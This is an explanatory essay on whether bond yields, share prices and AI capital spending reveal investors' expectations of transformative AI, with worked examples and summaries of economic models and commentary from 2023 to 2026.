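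To explain why earlier market prices cannot reflect this knowledge, Jakob imagines a machine that turns $1 into $100. If investors know that it will pay out eventually, with compensation for any delay, a patient buyer will pay $99 for it today. Suppose instead that it pays out one day after transformative AI arrives. The last owner gains nothing from it, so nobody would want to buy it just before then, and by the same reasoning nobody should want it now. Someone might still buy it hoping to resell it to a more foolish buyer.

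Spending more would help the investor but would barely affect interest rates. Jakob puts the world's annual saving at between a quarter and a third of its output. With output of around $100 trillion a year, that is $25 trillion to $33 trillion. A billionaire who spent an extra $1 billion a year would reduce saving by at most one part in 25,000. Jakob concluded that something like tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved, so interest rates reflect the views of upper-middle-class consumers in America and Europe more than those of the best-informed investors.

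The machine also illustrates the opposing argument. A 30-year bond itself pays out late, so anyone confident that transformative AI will arrive within 20 years should sell it to someone who disagrees and spend the proceeds. That is worth doing even if other investors never change their minds. But an investor who has sold all their bonds can push the price down further only by selling short, and a short seller profits only if other investors do change their minds.

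In the model that Andrews and Farboodi use, money is worthless after extinction or unlimited abundance, as Jakob supposes. Yields still rise when either comes closer, because all investors have the same information and all want to save less. The same prospect of worthless money that discourages a lone informed trader from raising yields therefore raises them when the typical saver expects transformative AI.

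The objection is stronger the more suddenly money loses its value. At 30% growth, the average person is 30% richer after one year and 3.7 times as rich after five. If σ is 1, a dollar is worth 77% as much to that person after one year and 27% as much after five. Interest rates would presumably jump as soon as such growth became obvious, so a short seller could collect while money still mattered. Extinction or overnight abundance would leave no time to collect.

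Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, made the argument about extinction in the comments on *AGI and the EMH*. Markets can anticipate an event because traders expect to collect once it has happened and everyone agrees that it has. After extinction, nobody would be left to agree. A trader who foresaw it could profit only if most other investors became convinced a few years in advance, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. He contrasted this with an asteroid, which everyone could agree was coming. A professional who bet on extinction would die if it happened, and would be embarrassed and lose their job if it didn't. On this argument, low yields show only that traders don't expect other people to become convinced soon.

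Another commenter replied that extinction after years of normality was only one possibility. AI might first speed up growth, or cause wars and terrorism, before it threatened everyone. The commenter expected interest rates to rise during that period, early enough for traders to profit. If so, low yields are still evidence against a gradual arrival of transformative AI, though not against a sudden one.

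### How Chow and colleagues respond

In the essay's comment thread, the authors replied that this kind of objection "proves too much". Anyone who bets against a price believes that other people have missed something and will notice it later. If that were a reason not to bet, no trader would ever correct a mistaken price. This reply works well against the general complaint that other traders are ignorant, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky, who had pointed out a difference between extinction and an ordinary bet. When a company reports its profits, even investors who expected something else have to accept the result, and those who bet correctly get paid. Nothing similar would force investors to agree about extinction before it happened.

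Chow and colleagues had already accepted in their essay that the market might never correct itself if unaligned AI killed everyone overnight, a scenario known as "foom". But they argued that anyone who refuses to bet for that reason must both expect such an abrupt takeoff and be very sceptical of the market's ability to gather information. If AI's effects became visible over several years, other investors would notice, yields would rise and the bet would pay off before the catastrophe.

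Chow and colleagues' academic paper also answers Jakob's claim about tens of millions of savers. They write that even if households never look ahead, interest rates will reflect a coming growth explosion or extinction as long as financial markets can foresee it. Hedge funds can sell bonds they expect to fall in price, which could move yields before households change their saving. But this reply assumes that the funds expect a fall in price from which they can benefit, and Jakob disputes that.

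Chow and colleagues also doubted that shrewd traders would pass up the profit to be made if yields were set to rise. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasury bonds, with an average duration of about four years. In their model, Cotra's timeline implies a rise in yields of three percentage points, which would reduce the bonds' value by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of the market's sensitivity to interest rates came from bonds with more than ten years to maturity. If only those bonds' yields rose, the loss would be about $1.1 trillion, which Chow and colleagues rounded down to $1 trillion.

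That figure is what bondholders would lose, though, and traders could not expect to earn all of it. To do so, they would have to sell every long-term Treasury bond short at today's price without pushing the price down. Even a small fraction of $1 trillion would attract plenty of hedge funds. The estimate is therefore a good answer to the objection that research would not be worth the cost, but it does not help a trader judge whether yields will rise in time.

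### The short-bond trade in numbers

Chow and colleagues suggested that individual investors sell short a fund of long-term inflation-linked Treasury bonds with a duration of 20 years. They estimated that a three-point rise in yields would cut its price by 60% (20 × 3). This first-order approximation overstates the fall, because a bond's price drops more slowly as its yield climbs. A single payment due in 20 years would lose about 45% of its value, so an investor who had sold $100 of such bonds short could buy them back for about $55.

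Waiting for that to happen costs money. A short seller pays fees and owes the bond's returns to whoever lent it, while earning interest on the cash from the sale. In some periods the interest covers these costs, but an investor cannot count on that for a decade. Suppose that waiting costs c dollars a year for every $100 of bonds sold. If the market notices, it does so after five years, and if it has not noticed after ten, the investor gives up with yields unchanged. With a probability p that the market notices in time, the average profit is

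p × (45 − 5c) − (1 − p) × 10c

| Chance that the market notices in time | Average profit if waiting costs $1 a year | $2 a year | $3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$5.00 | −$14.50 | −$24.00 |
| 25% | $2.50 | −$6.25 | −$15.00 |
| 50% | $15.00 | $7.50 | $0.00 |
| 75% | $27.50 | $21.25 | $15.00 |

The trade breaks even at a probability of 20% if waiting costs $1 a year, 36% if it costs $2 and 50% if it costs $3. With the simpler estimate of a 60% fall in price, the break-even point at $2 a year would be 29%.

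These probabilities differ from an investor's AI timeline because they also depend on whether bond yields rise in time. Suppose an investor thinks transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving within about ten years, but that even if it does, there is only a 50% chance that yields will rise early enough for the trade to succeed. The chance of success is then 30%, and at a cost of $2 a year the trade loses $3.50 on average. This investor expects transformative AI much sooner than market prices imply, but still has no reason to sell bonds. The averages also overstate the trade's value because they count every dollar equally. If AI turns out to be slow, the investor loses money they still need, and if yields rise only a year before AI transforms the economy, the winnings are useful for only that year.

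As a bolder bet, Chow and colleagues mentioned an exchange-traded fund that bets against long-term Treasury bonds with triple leverage. They calculated that a three-point rise in yields would earn 162%, a return they called "mouth-watering". A commenter on *AGI and the EMH* objected that 162% over ten years is only about 10% a year, roughly what an ordinary share fund had earned. The same commenter thought the fund would lose about 80% over a decade if AI did not arrive. If both outcomes were equally likely, $10,000 would grow to $14,100 on average, or 3.5% a year. Someone else replied that the full 162% would come within a year if yields jumped that soon. The bet is therefore most attractive to people who expect yields to jump soon, regardless of when they think AI will arrive.

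### Borrowing now to spend or give

Investors can benefit from borrowing without convincing anybody else. As in the example of the $10 loan, someone who expects extinction benefits because the debt may never have to be repaid, and someone who expects explosive growth benefits because the debt would be easy to repay after years of that growth. Chow and colleagues stress that this reasoning holds even if the market never corrects itself, so the possibility of "foom" does not weaken it.

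They suggested that philanthropists with short timelines could borrow while rates were low and spend the money immediately, for example on AI safety research, and called this "impatient philanthropy". A foundation could follow the same logic without borrowing, by spending its endowment faster. More generally, they advised donors to plan with their own discount rate when it differs from the market's.

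Individuals would find this difficult in practice. As commenters on *AGI and the EMH* pointed out, few lenders will make a large unsecured loan and wait 15 years for most of the repayment, because most people who wanted such a loan would default. Student loans come closest. A secured lender may demand more collateral or end the loan early if markets move against the borrower. One commenter would consider borrowing for AI safety only if timelines became blatantly shorter, long-term loans were available and there was something useful to buy with the money.

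The personal benefit of spending sooner is also smaller than it may seem. Someone with $2 million to spend over 40 years would normally spend $50,000 a year. If they now see an even chance that the world will end in five years, σ is 1, and savings earn no interest, their best plan is to spend about $89,000 a year for five years and $44,000 a year after that. This drastic change benefits them only about as much as spending 3.7% more every year would. A moderately expensive loan could cancel that benefit.

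So someone who believes in short timelines can sensibly act on that belief without relying on other people's opinions, but doing so has little effect on bond prices. Selling bonds short on a large scale would move prices more, but it is profitable only if those opinions change in time.

### What investors with short timelines have done

Some people have made the bond trade. Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds. More often, people with short timelines have bought shares. An investor who commented under Jakob's post knew many others who expected transformative AI soon, and said they bet on AI companies because the returns were better than from betting on interest rates. They also liked cheap 30-year mortgages, one of the few ways a household can borrow for decades at a low rate. These investors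 gave some weight to futures in which property rights survived and owners of AI companies or computer chips kept their gains, so they did not accept Jakob's premise that money would stop mattering.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, is the best-known attempt to build a business on short timelines. Shleifer and Vishny's mechanism can work in reverse for such a fund, since good returns attract clients and give the manager's views more weight in the market. But if the manager mostly buys shares, this affects share prices much more than the yield on a 30-year bond.

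A high return would be weak evidence that the manager's timeline was right. AI shares can do well because AI is profitable, even without any prospect of 30% growth. Suppose the chance of a boom in AI shares is 80% if transformative AI is less than ten years away and 50% if it is not. Someone who began with a 10% probability of such a short timeline should raise it to only 15% after seeing a boom. Ten funds that profit from the same boom are little more evidence than one, because they have all made nearly the same bet. Funds that use borrowed money will show the largest gains, and those that fail tend to go unnoticed.

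The bond trade has been profitable too. The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% in March 2026, which would have earned a short seller about 20% before costs on bonds with a duration of 20 years. But Halperin attributes the rise mostly to causes other than AI, so someone who sold bonds because of AI may have profited for a different reason.

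## The reply that interest rates could stay low even if transformative AI were expected

Interest rates might not rise even if investors expected transformative AI, so an investor who sold bonds because of AI could be right about AI, have plenty of time and capital, and still lose money. Several economists have described how this could happen. They accept that prices reflect public information but dispute Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's claim that expected growth raises interest rates. Their mechanisms do little to explain why a risk of extinction would not raise rates, since that risk makes a bond worth less to rich and poor buyers alike.

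### Unequal gains and the household that prices the bond

In 2026 the economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The risk-free rate in the model falls to near zero, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, the same rise in growth would add nine percentage points to the real interest rate. The model's equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%. The effect on bond yields is small and negative at every maturity, even if AI spreads very quickly.

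The Ramsey rule treats the economy as a single household with average consumption. Maresca's model has several kinds of household, some of which live on their wages and cannot buy risky assets such as shares. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca's explanation that these workers save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They can save only in safe bonds, so they bid up bond prices and yields fall. Shareholders expect to be much richer and have little reason to keep their bonds. Once they have sold them, their optimism can raise yields further only if they borrow. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the people who price the bond may then expect to consume less while the economy as a whole consumes more.

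The huge equity premium can persist for the same reason. Workers who earn almost nothing on bonds would like to buy shares that return 20% more, but in the model they can't.

A two-household example shows how much growth in average spending can differ from growth in the bond buyer's spending. Suppose an owner of AI capital and a worker each spend $50,000 a year today. Both know that in ten years the owner will spend $500,000 a year, while the worker's wages will pay for only $40,000. Average spending rises from $50,000 to $270,000, or 18.4% a year. If σ is 1 and impatience is 1% a year, the Ramsey rule applied to the average gives an interest rate of 19.6%.

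The worker sees things differently. A dollar is worth 25% more to someone who spends $40,000 than to someone who spends $50,000, and ten years of impatience take off about 10%. The worker would therefore pay $1.13 today for a safe dollar in ten years, a yield of −1.2%. The owner would borrow at any rate up to 27%. The market rate then depends on how much the owner is able to borrow from the worker:

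| Amount the worker lends today | Interest rate over ten years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.2% |
| $5,000 | 1.1% |
| $10,000 | 4.3% |
| $15,000 | 9.1% |
| $20,200 (the owner can borrow freely) | 19.6% |

If households can borrow freely, the interest rate is the one the Ramsey rule gives for the average household, however unequal the gains. Inequality lowers the rate in this example only because something limits how much the owner can borrow against future wealth. If the owner can borrow only about $8,100, the rate is 3%, the same as it would be if there were no AI and both households expected 2% growth, so an economist could not use the rate alone to tell which case is true.

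In a formula from the academic paper by Chow and colleagues, the effect of growth on the interest rate depends on how the income of the marginal saver, the person who most wants to save, responds to a rise in total income. They conclude that higher future consumption "unambiguously increases the real rate", which holds if the marginal saver's income rises with everyone else's. In the example, the marginal saver's income falls as total income rises.

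### Why the gainers might still set the rate

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish replied in *AGI and the EMH* that the people who gain most would dominate the interest rate because of their wealth. In the two-household example, this holds for an owner who can borrow freely but not for one who cannot borrow at all.

Government debt makes their reply stronger than the example suggests. A Treasury bond has the same effect on the worker as a loan to the owner, since somebody has to hold it, and American government debt is about as large as a year's national output. If anxious workers cannot absorb that much, yields have to rise until richer people will hold the rest, and those people's expectations about AI then affect the price after all. Workers also probably wouldn't be shut out of the stock market, at least in America, where many employees own shares through their retirement accounts.

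Workers might also share in the gains. The three authors argued that growth of 30% a year could hardly leave them out, and governments might also redistribute the money. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that such growth would be so great a "bonanza" that one could hope institutions would give everyone a share, though he thought economists had done surprisingly little work on how to do this.

Sharing a modest part of the gains would make a large difference. In the example, a tax that moved 12% of the owner's future spending to the worker would let the worker spend $100,000 in ten years. The interest rate would then be 8.2% even if the owner could not borrow. But the transfer would affect today's rate only if workers already expected it. Workers who doubt that a future government will share the gains have good reason to keep saving.

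### Maresca's earlier model of a race to own capital

A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, households compete to own capital, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% before AI arrives, compared with about 3% without that competition.

When AI arrives in the 2025 model, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI replaces all human workers. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the income from it now goes to whoever controls the AI. A household that owns capital k, when the average household owns K, receives AI labour in proportion to

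(k/K)^λ

The parameter λ measures how much a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is zero, every household gets an equal amount of AI labour, which amounts to keeping its old wage. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

Each household therefore wants to own more capital than its neighbours on the day AI arrives, and bonds do not help it do so. Suppose capital earns 3% a year, AI has a 5% chance of arriving next year, and each $100 of capital would then bring AI labour worth $140. That prospect is worth $7 on average, so a bond has to pay about 10% before anyone will hold it. Maresca calculated the rates for two forecasts of when AI will arrive, Cotra's and one from the forecasting website Metaculus, which puts more weight on the next few years:

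| Forecast | How households share AI labour | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Equally | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | In proportion to capital | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | Equally | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | In proportion to capital | 16.34% | 12.47% |

Making wealth matter even more adds little. With λ at 4, the highest one-year rate is 18.5%.

The race leaves everybody worse off because all households start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so nobody gets ahead. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice harms the group. Households begin by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Without the race, they would spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, running down their capital because they expect to be rich later.

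Fear of losing income from work makes people save more in both of Maresca's models, but whether bond rates rise or fall depends on which assets they can buy. Bond rates rise in the 2025 model because everyone can buy capital and so avoids bonds, but they fall in the 2026 model because the worried workers can buy only bonds.

The 2025 result also depends on the formula counting only capital as wealth. Maresca describes a contest in which richer households win more AI labour, but under the formula a rich household that held only Treasury bonds would win none. If bonds counted equally, households would have no special reason to prefer capital, and the one-year bond rate would match the return on capital. That return falls as households accumulate more capital, so the contest would probably push short-term rates down.

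Maresca does not think the second paper refutes the first. Blockworks quotes him as writing that the two "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Some people who fear for their wages will buy shares in AI companies, and others will put money in a savings account. If these choices push interest rates in opposite directions by about the same amount, rates could look quite ordinary.

### Precautionary saving

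People may also save more because they might become poorer, even if they expect to become richer. Suppose a worker has a 90% chance of tripling their consumption in ten years and a 10% chance of losing 80% of it. On average, their consumption will be 2.7 times as high. If σ is 1, they will accept a yield of 3.3% on a ten-year bond, close to the rate without AI. If they were certain to triple their consumption, they would demand 12.7%. If σ is 2, a worker with the same odds as before would accept −8.2%, although in practice they would hoard cash or goods first.

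PIMCO, a large bond fund manager, suggests that fear of losing work is one reason AI might lower interest rates. It argues that the technology boom of the late 1990s made workers more productive and raised incomes widely, whereas it reads today's share prices as a sign that a narrower group of capital owners will collect most of the gains from AI. PIMCO has an interest in finding reasons to buy bonds, but the link between fear of losing work and lower interest rates is standard economics.

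Risk to the economy as a whole can also hold interest rates down. Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI will bring long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. In their model, the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the equity premium rises by about three points. Their assumptions correspond to a σ of 1 in the Ramsey rule, so an increase in growth from 2% to 7% would add five points to the risk-free rate if it were certain, but risk offsets most of that increase.

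It is much harder for general uncertainty to offset growth of 30%. In the Ramsey rule with uncertainty, precautionary saving lowers the interest rate by ½σ²V, where V is the variance of growth. To cancel 28 extra points of growth when σ is 1, growth would need a standard deviation of about 75 percentage points a year. With σ at 3, it would still need about 43 points, whereas consumption growth in rich countries normally varies by a few points. A particular danger, such as a 10% chance of losing most of one's income, is a more plausible way to keep rates low than growth this variable.

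### A savings glut among the owners of AI capital

People who gain from AI could also save more, not just those who fear being left behind. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes how the winners' extra saving could lower interest rates. Rich people tend to save a larger share of their income, so if AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, total saving could rise.

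Workers in Caballero's model spend everything they earn. Capital owners value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate at which they are content to hold wealth of W is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience and θ measures how much they value wealth itself. If ρ is 4% and θW is one third, the interest rate is 3%. If the owners' wealth then triples, the rate falls to 2%, and if it grows ninefold, the rate falls to 1%.

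The process can reinforce itself. AI does work that employees used to do, which makes capital owners richer and lowers the interest rate. A lower rate makes it worthwhile to keep more capital, which makes the owners richer still. The economy can therefore settle with either little AI capital or a lot. Wages are higher in the second case, even though workers receive a smaller share of output. So rates can end up low even if nobody expects to become poorer, unlike in the two-household example, where the workers do.

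The economy can reach the second state only through an investment boom, and interest rates rise during the boom. In Caballero's model, investors must stay overly optimistic about AI long enough to build the capital. If they lose that optimism too early, the economy falls back to the first state.

The effect on bonds therefore depends on their maturity. Suppose short-term rates would be 3% without AI, but rise to 5% during a five-year boom and then fall to 1%. If investors demand no extra return for holding long bonds, a ten-year bond would yield about 3%, the same as without AI, and a 30-year bond would yield about 1.7%. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that Caballero's model may explain why yields fall when companies release new AI systems. That explanation works only if investors price in the low rates that follow the boom.

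This mechanism is a good explanation of why rates might be low after AI capital is in place, but it also doesn't explain low rates during decades of explosive growth. Caballero's two long-run states have no growth. On the way between them, the interest rate equals ρ − θc plus the growth rate of c, where c is the owners' consumption. Growth raises the rate one for one, as in the Ramsey rule when σ is 1, and the desire for wealth lowers it by θc. In the example above, where owners' wealth grows ninefold, θc is three percentage points. It would have to be about ten times as large to cancel 30% growth.

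### Safer government debt

The mechanisms so far treat Treasury bonds as perfectly safe. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, treat them as risky. The government has to pay its debts out of future primary surpluses, meaning the tax revenue left after all spending except interest. When investors worry about those surpluses, they want a higher yield. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, describes Treasuries selling off after bad fiscal news. Good news about AI could instead raise Treasury prices and lower yields.

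Growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending, because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets while existing government pensions rise only with prices. Kung and colleagues use rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, under which productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade reduces revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's $32.1 trillion debt. An extra half point would keep the debt at about 124% of national output in 2055, instead of 172%.

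A gain of $1.3 trillion is about 4% of the debt's value. For bonds with a duration of about six years, that means yields roughly 0.7 percentage points lower, which is the figure Kung and colleagues give. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the same essay also puts the fall at 1.01 points and gives two different figures for how strongly revenue responds to growth. A reader asked in the comments how Kung and colleagues could predict a fall in yields without knowing how much of the good news was already reflected in prices. They could do so only if the news were a surprise.

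This account keeps the link between growth and the risk-free rate. Kung and colleagues assume that real interest rates rise about one for one with productivity growth in the long run, and without that assumption the gain would be $2.5 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion. They argue only that Treasury yields also include compensation for risk, which shrinks when the government's finances improve. If investors now receive one or two percentage points for this risk, eliminating that compensation could offset the effect of only one or two extra points of growth when σ is 1, far short of 28.

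Politicians might also spend the windfall. Kung and colleagues point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. PIMCO, which finds the fiscal explanation plausible, notes that it leaves out possible increases in transfer payments. If AI put many people out of work, the government would presumably have to support them.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this mechanism in credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default. If AI news made American debt safer, this insurance should have become cheaper around the release of new AI systems, but they found no strong pattern. This is evidence against a change in the risk of outright default, but weaker evidence against the mechanism as a whole, because default swaps don't pay out when inflation erodes a bond's value. Kung and colleagues attribute about 0.4 points of the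 1.01-point fall in yields to lower expected inflation. Lower expected inflation cannot explain a fall in the real yields on TIPS, which already protect their holders against inflation.

### Better goods and new goods

In January 2025 Marginal Revolution published an objection by Nicholas Decker that would apply even if everyone gained equally and nobody faced any risk. Decker distinguishes between growth that produces more of the same goods from the same resources and growth that makes new kinds of consumption possible. Television sets, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. Decker argues that if goods improved greatly but their prices stayed the same, an extra dollar would bring more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then want to save more, which would push interest rates down, so falling rates could be a sign that AGI is coming.

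Better quality alone does not guarantee this. Suppose someone spends x dollars on goods of quality q and gets satisfaction u(qx). An extra dollar is then worth q × u′(qx). If marginal utility falls with consumption as the Ramsey rule assumes, this equals

q^(1−σ) × x^(−σ)

When σ is 1, better goods don't change the value of an extra dollar. If goods become twice as good, a dollar buys twice as much quality, but each unit of quality is worth half as much because people already have more of it. When σ is above 1, better goods make an extra dollar less valuable. Decker's conclusion therefore follows from better quality alone only if σ is below 1.

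A better argument is that new kinds of goods can give people new uses for money. Suppose people expected a treatment to appear in 2040 that cost $100,000 and added ten healthy years to their lives. They would have a strong reason to save for it even if they also expected to be much richer by then. Commenters on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a forum post on the same objection, suggested that AI could make money more valuable by lengthening life. One added that this would depend on the cost of lengthening life, how much more the second extra century cost than the first, and how heavily people discounted the future.

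A commenter in that discussion thought that new goods had historically slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar without reversing it, and expected the same if AI sped up growth. On this view, nobody can read investors' beliefs about AGI directly from interest rates, but low rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect it soon. Chow and colleagues accept this caveat, and how much it weakens their argument depends on the size of the effect of new goods. If new goods halved σ from 1 to 0.5, an expected rise in growth from 2% to 30% would still add 14 percentage points to the real interest rate.

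## The claim that share prices already reflect transformative AI

Even if bond yields can stay low while investors expect transformative AI, their expectations might show up in high share prices for the companies that build it. Those prices have risen. A commenter on the share appendix to Chow and colleagues' 2023 essay put the value of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, at $400 billion. By 6 October 2026, Nvidia was about to become the first company worth $6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026).

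### What investors are paying for

OpenAI and Anthropic are worth much less than Nvidia, but their valuations have also risen quickly. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, reports that OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Their combined sales were then running at about $71 billion a year. By early October, the press was discussing valuations of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and at least $2 trillion for Anthropic.

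Peterson calculated how much revenue would justify the spring valuations. If investors require a return of 15% a year and the two companies eventually keep 25% of their revenue as cash, they would need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion in the tenth year. If investors require 10% and the companies keep 40%, they would need $733 billion. At the higher valuations under discussion in October, the figures rise to $5.37 trillion and $1.41 trillion.

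Revenue on that scale would make them two of the most successful companies in history, but it would not require transformative AI. Even $5.4 trillion is only about 5% of current world output. If world output grew by 30% a year for ten years, $5.4 trillion would be less than 0.5% of it.

Nvidia's price is also less extravagant than it looks. Bloomberg described its valuation in October as near multi-year lows, presumably meaning the share price relative to expected profits. If so, expected profits had grown faster than the share price, and investors were paying less for each dollar of expected profit than they had a few years earlier. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is a financial bubble, puts Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter at $81.6 billion, of which $75.2 billion came from data centres. An investor could justify Nvidia's price by expecting several more good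 years of chip sales. Opinion about the company also changes quickly. Nvidia overtook Apple in early November to become the world's most valuable company again (Ehsan, 2026, *Nvidia Took Back the World's Biggest Company Title From Apple*), but had lost the title by 13 November after a steep slide (Thoelcke, 2026, *Nvidia Lost the World's Most Valuable Company Title*).

### What the spending on AI implies

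The best evidence that companies expect very large effects from AI is how much they spend. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 forecast is about 2.4% of American GDP, whereas telecommunications investment peaked at roughly 1.5% in the late 1990s.

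Wachter and Wachter assume that this spending will at least break even and ask how much more productive AI would have to become for that to happen. They treat $155 billion a year as the normal level of investment. Since a quarter of AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, that is enough to maintain $620 billion of capital. In their model, the amount of capital companies want is proportional to productivity. If AI productivity rises by a factor of m, companies must therefore expand their capital from $620 billion to m times that amount, and replace what wears out along the way. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, this costs (in billions of dollars)

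620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 0.75m)

Wachter and Wachter put actual and expected spending over those years at $2,452 billion, which makes m about 2.7. That total includes their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which no company had given formal guidance. Applying the same method only to 2024–2026 gives an m of about 2.0.

A 2.7-fold gain in a sector that produced about 3% of output adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030. That is still large next to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. To get bigger effects, Wachter and Wachter allow for another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, each with a probability of 50%:

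| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Average extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points |

Wachter and Wachter call the last outcome a "singularity", although it falls far short of 30% annual growth. The investment data support only the first row. They chose the 50% probabilities to represent the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a boom will occur, rather than inferring them from spending.

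Wachter and Wachter derive their long-run estimate of 7% growth from share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, stood at 94 times its annual dividends, so shareholders were receiving about 1% a year in dividends. Wachter and Wachter add an assumed equity premium of five percentage points to the 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7% to get a required return of roughly 8%. Shareholders who require 8% and receive 1% in dividends must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year.

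This estimate depends heavily on the equity premium, which nobody can observe. A premium of three percentage points would reduce the implied growth rate to about 4.6%. The calculation also leaves out share buybacks, which return a great deal of cash to shareholders.

A more serious problem is that the calculation holds the required return at 8% however fast investors expect the economy to grow. Wachter and Wachter drop that assumption in the part of their paper on interest rates. Faster growth then raises the required return by the same amount, so a claim on everything people will ever consume costs 49.5 times current consumption, with or without AI booms. If the S&P 500 behaved like that claim, its high price relative to dividends would contain no information about growth.

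Wachter and Wachter also acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic, or may be overinvesting because each company hopes to win a race that only a few can win. To test the second possibility, they repeated the calculation assuming that each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain still ranged from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The race is therefore less likely to explain the whole result, but the test does not rule out shared optimism.

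### When growth leaves share prices unchanged

Faster growth need not raise share prices, because investors may also require a higher return. Under the formula P = D / (r − g), a share that will pay a dividend (D) of $4 next year is worth $100 if investors require a return (r) of 6% and expect growth (g) of 2%. Now suppose AI persuades them that growth will be 5%. The new price depends on what happens to r:

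| Rise in the required return | New required return | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | $400 |
| 2 points | 8% | $133 |
| 3 points | 9% | $100 |
| 4.5 points | 10.5% | $73 |

Under the Ramsey rule, r rises by three points when σ is 1 and by 4.5 points when σ is 1.5. Expecting much faster growth could therefore quadruple the price, leave it unchanged or cut it by a quarter. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite an argument by John Cochrane that a fall in price is the realistic case. Andrews and Farboodi study bonds for a related reason. A share's price may change because investors expect different payments or because they value those payments differently, and the price alone is not enough to separate the two.

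The same arithmetic makes it hard to believe that share prices reflect explosive growth while bond prices do not. Chow and colleagues point out that the real interest rate affects the price of every asset, because investors use it to discount future profits. If investors expected profits across the whole market to grow by 30% a year for ten years instead of 2%, and kept discounting them at ordinary rates, shares would be worth roughly eleven times as much, and the market as a whole has not risen by anything close to that.

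One commenter on the appendix defended a narrower use of share prices, comparing chipmakers with other companies, since a higher discount rate affects all shares. Most chipmakers are listed, new rivals struggle to displace them, and they profit whenever demand for computing rises. Buying Nvidia on that reasoning would have been very profitable, because the company is now worth many times what it was then. But a high relative price shows only that investors expect Nvidia's profits to grow faster than other companies'. They would expect that in an ordinary investment boom too. Another commenter noted that nobody can observe what Nvidia would be worth if investors gave AGI no chance.

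### Who would collect the profits

An investor who correctly forecast transformative AI would still not know what an AI company's shares were worth, because they would be worthless if AI caused extinction. Suppose successful AI would triple the company's value, and investors see a 20% chance of that, a 40% chance of extinction and a 40% chance that nothing changes. The shares are then worth exactly what they would be if nobody expected AI to matter (0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 1). Even this calculation overstates their value, because it assumes a dollar would be as useful in the boom as it is today.

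Shareholders might not keep the profits either. When Chow and colleagues wrote their appendix, OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and others were proposing a "Windfall Clause" under which AI companies would give away extreme profits. Chow and colleagues also thought it extremely plausible that a government would try to nationalise a company that developed transformative AI. If several companies sell equally good models, competition will lower prices and customers will get most of the benefit. Peterson adds that the profits may go to whoever owns the factories or distribution networks needed to turn an invention into a product. For example, an AI company whose model discovers a drug might earn only its usual fee for use of the model.

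The winner might also be a company whose shares the public cannot buy. In early 2023, investors who expected OpenAI to succeed could bet on it only indirectly, mainly through Microsoft. A commenter multiplied the maximum return on Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment, $105 billion, by Microsoft's price-to-revenue ratio of ten, and calculated that the deal could raise Microsoft's value by $1 trillion, or about 60%. Another pointed out that the $105 billion would arrive over many years, whereas the ratio applied to annual revenue. Microsoft's shares rose by about 1% when it confirmed the deal, though some of the benefit may already have been in the price.

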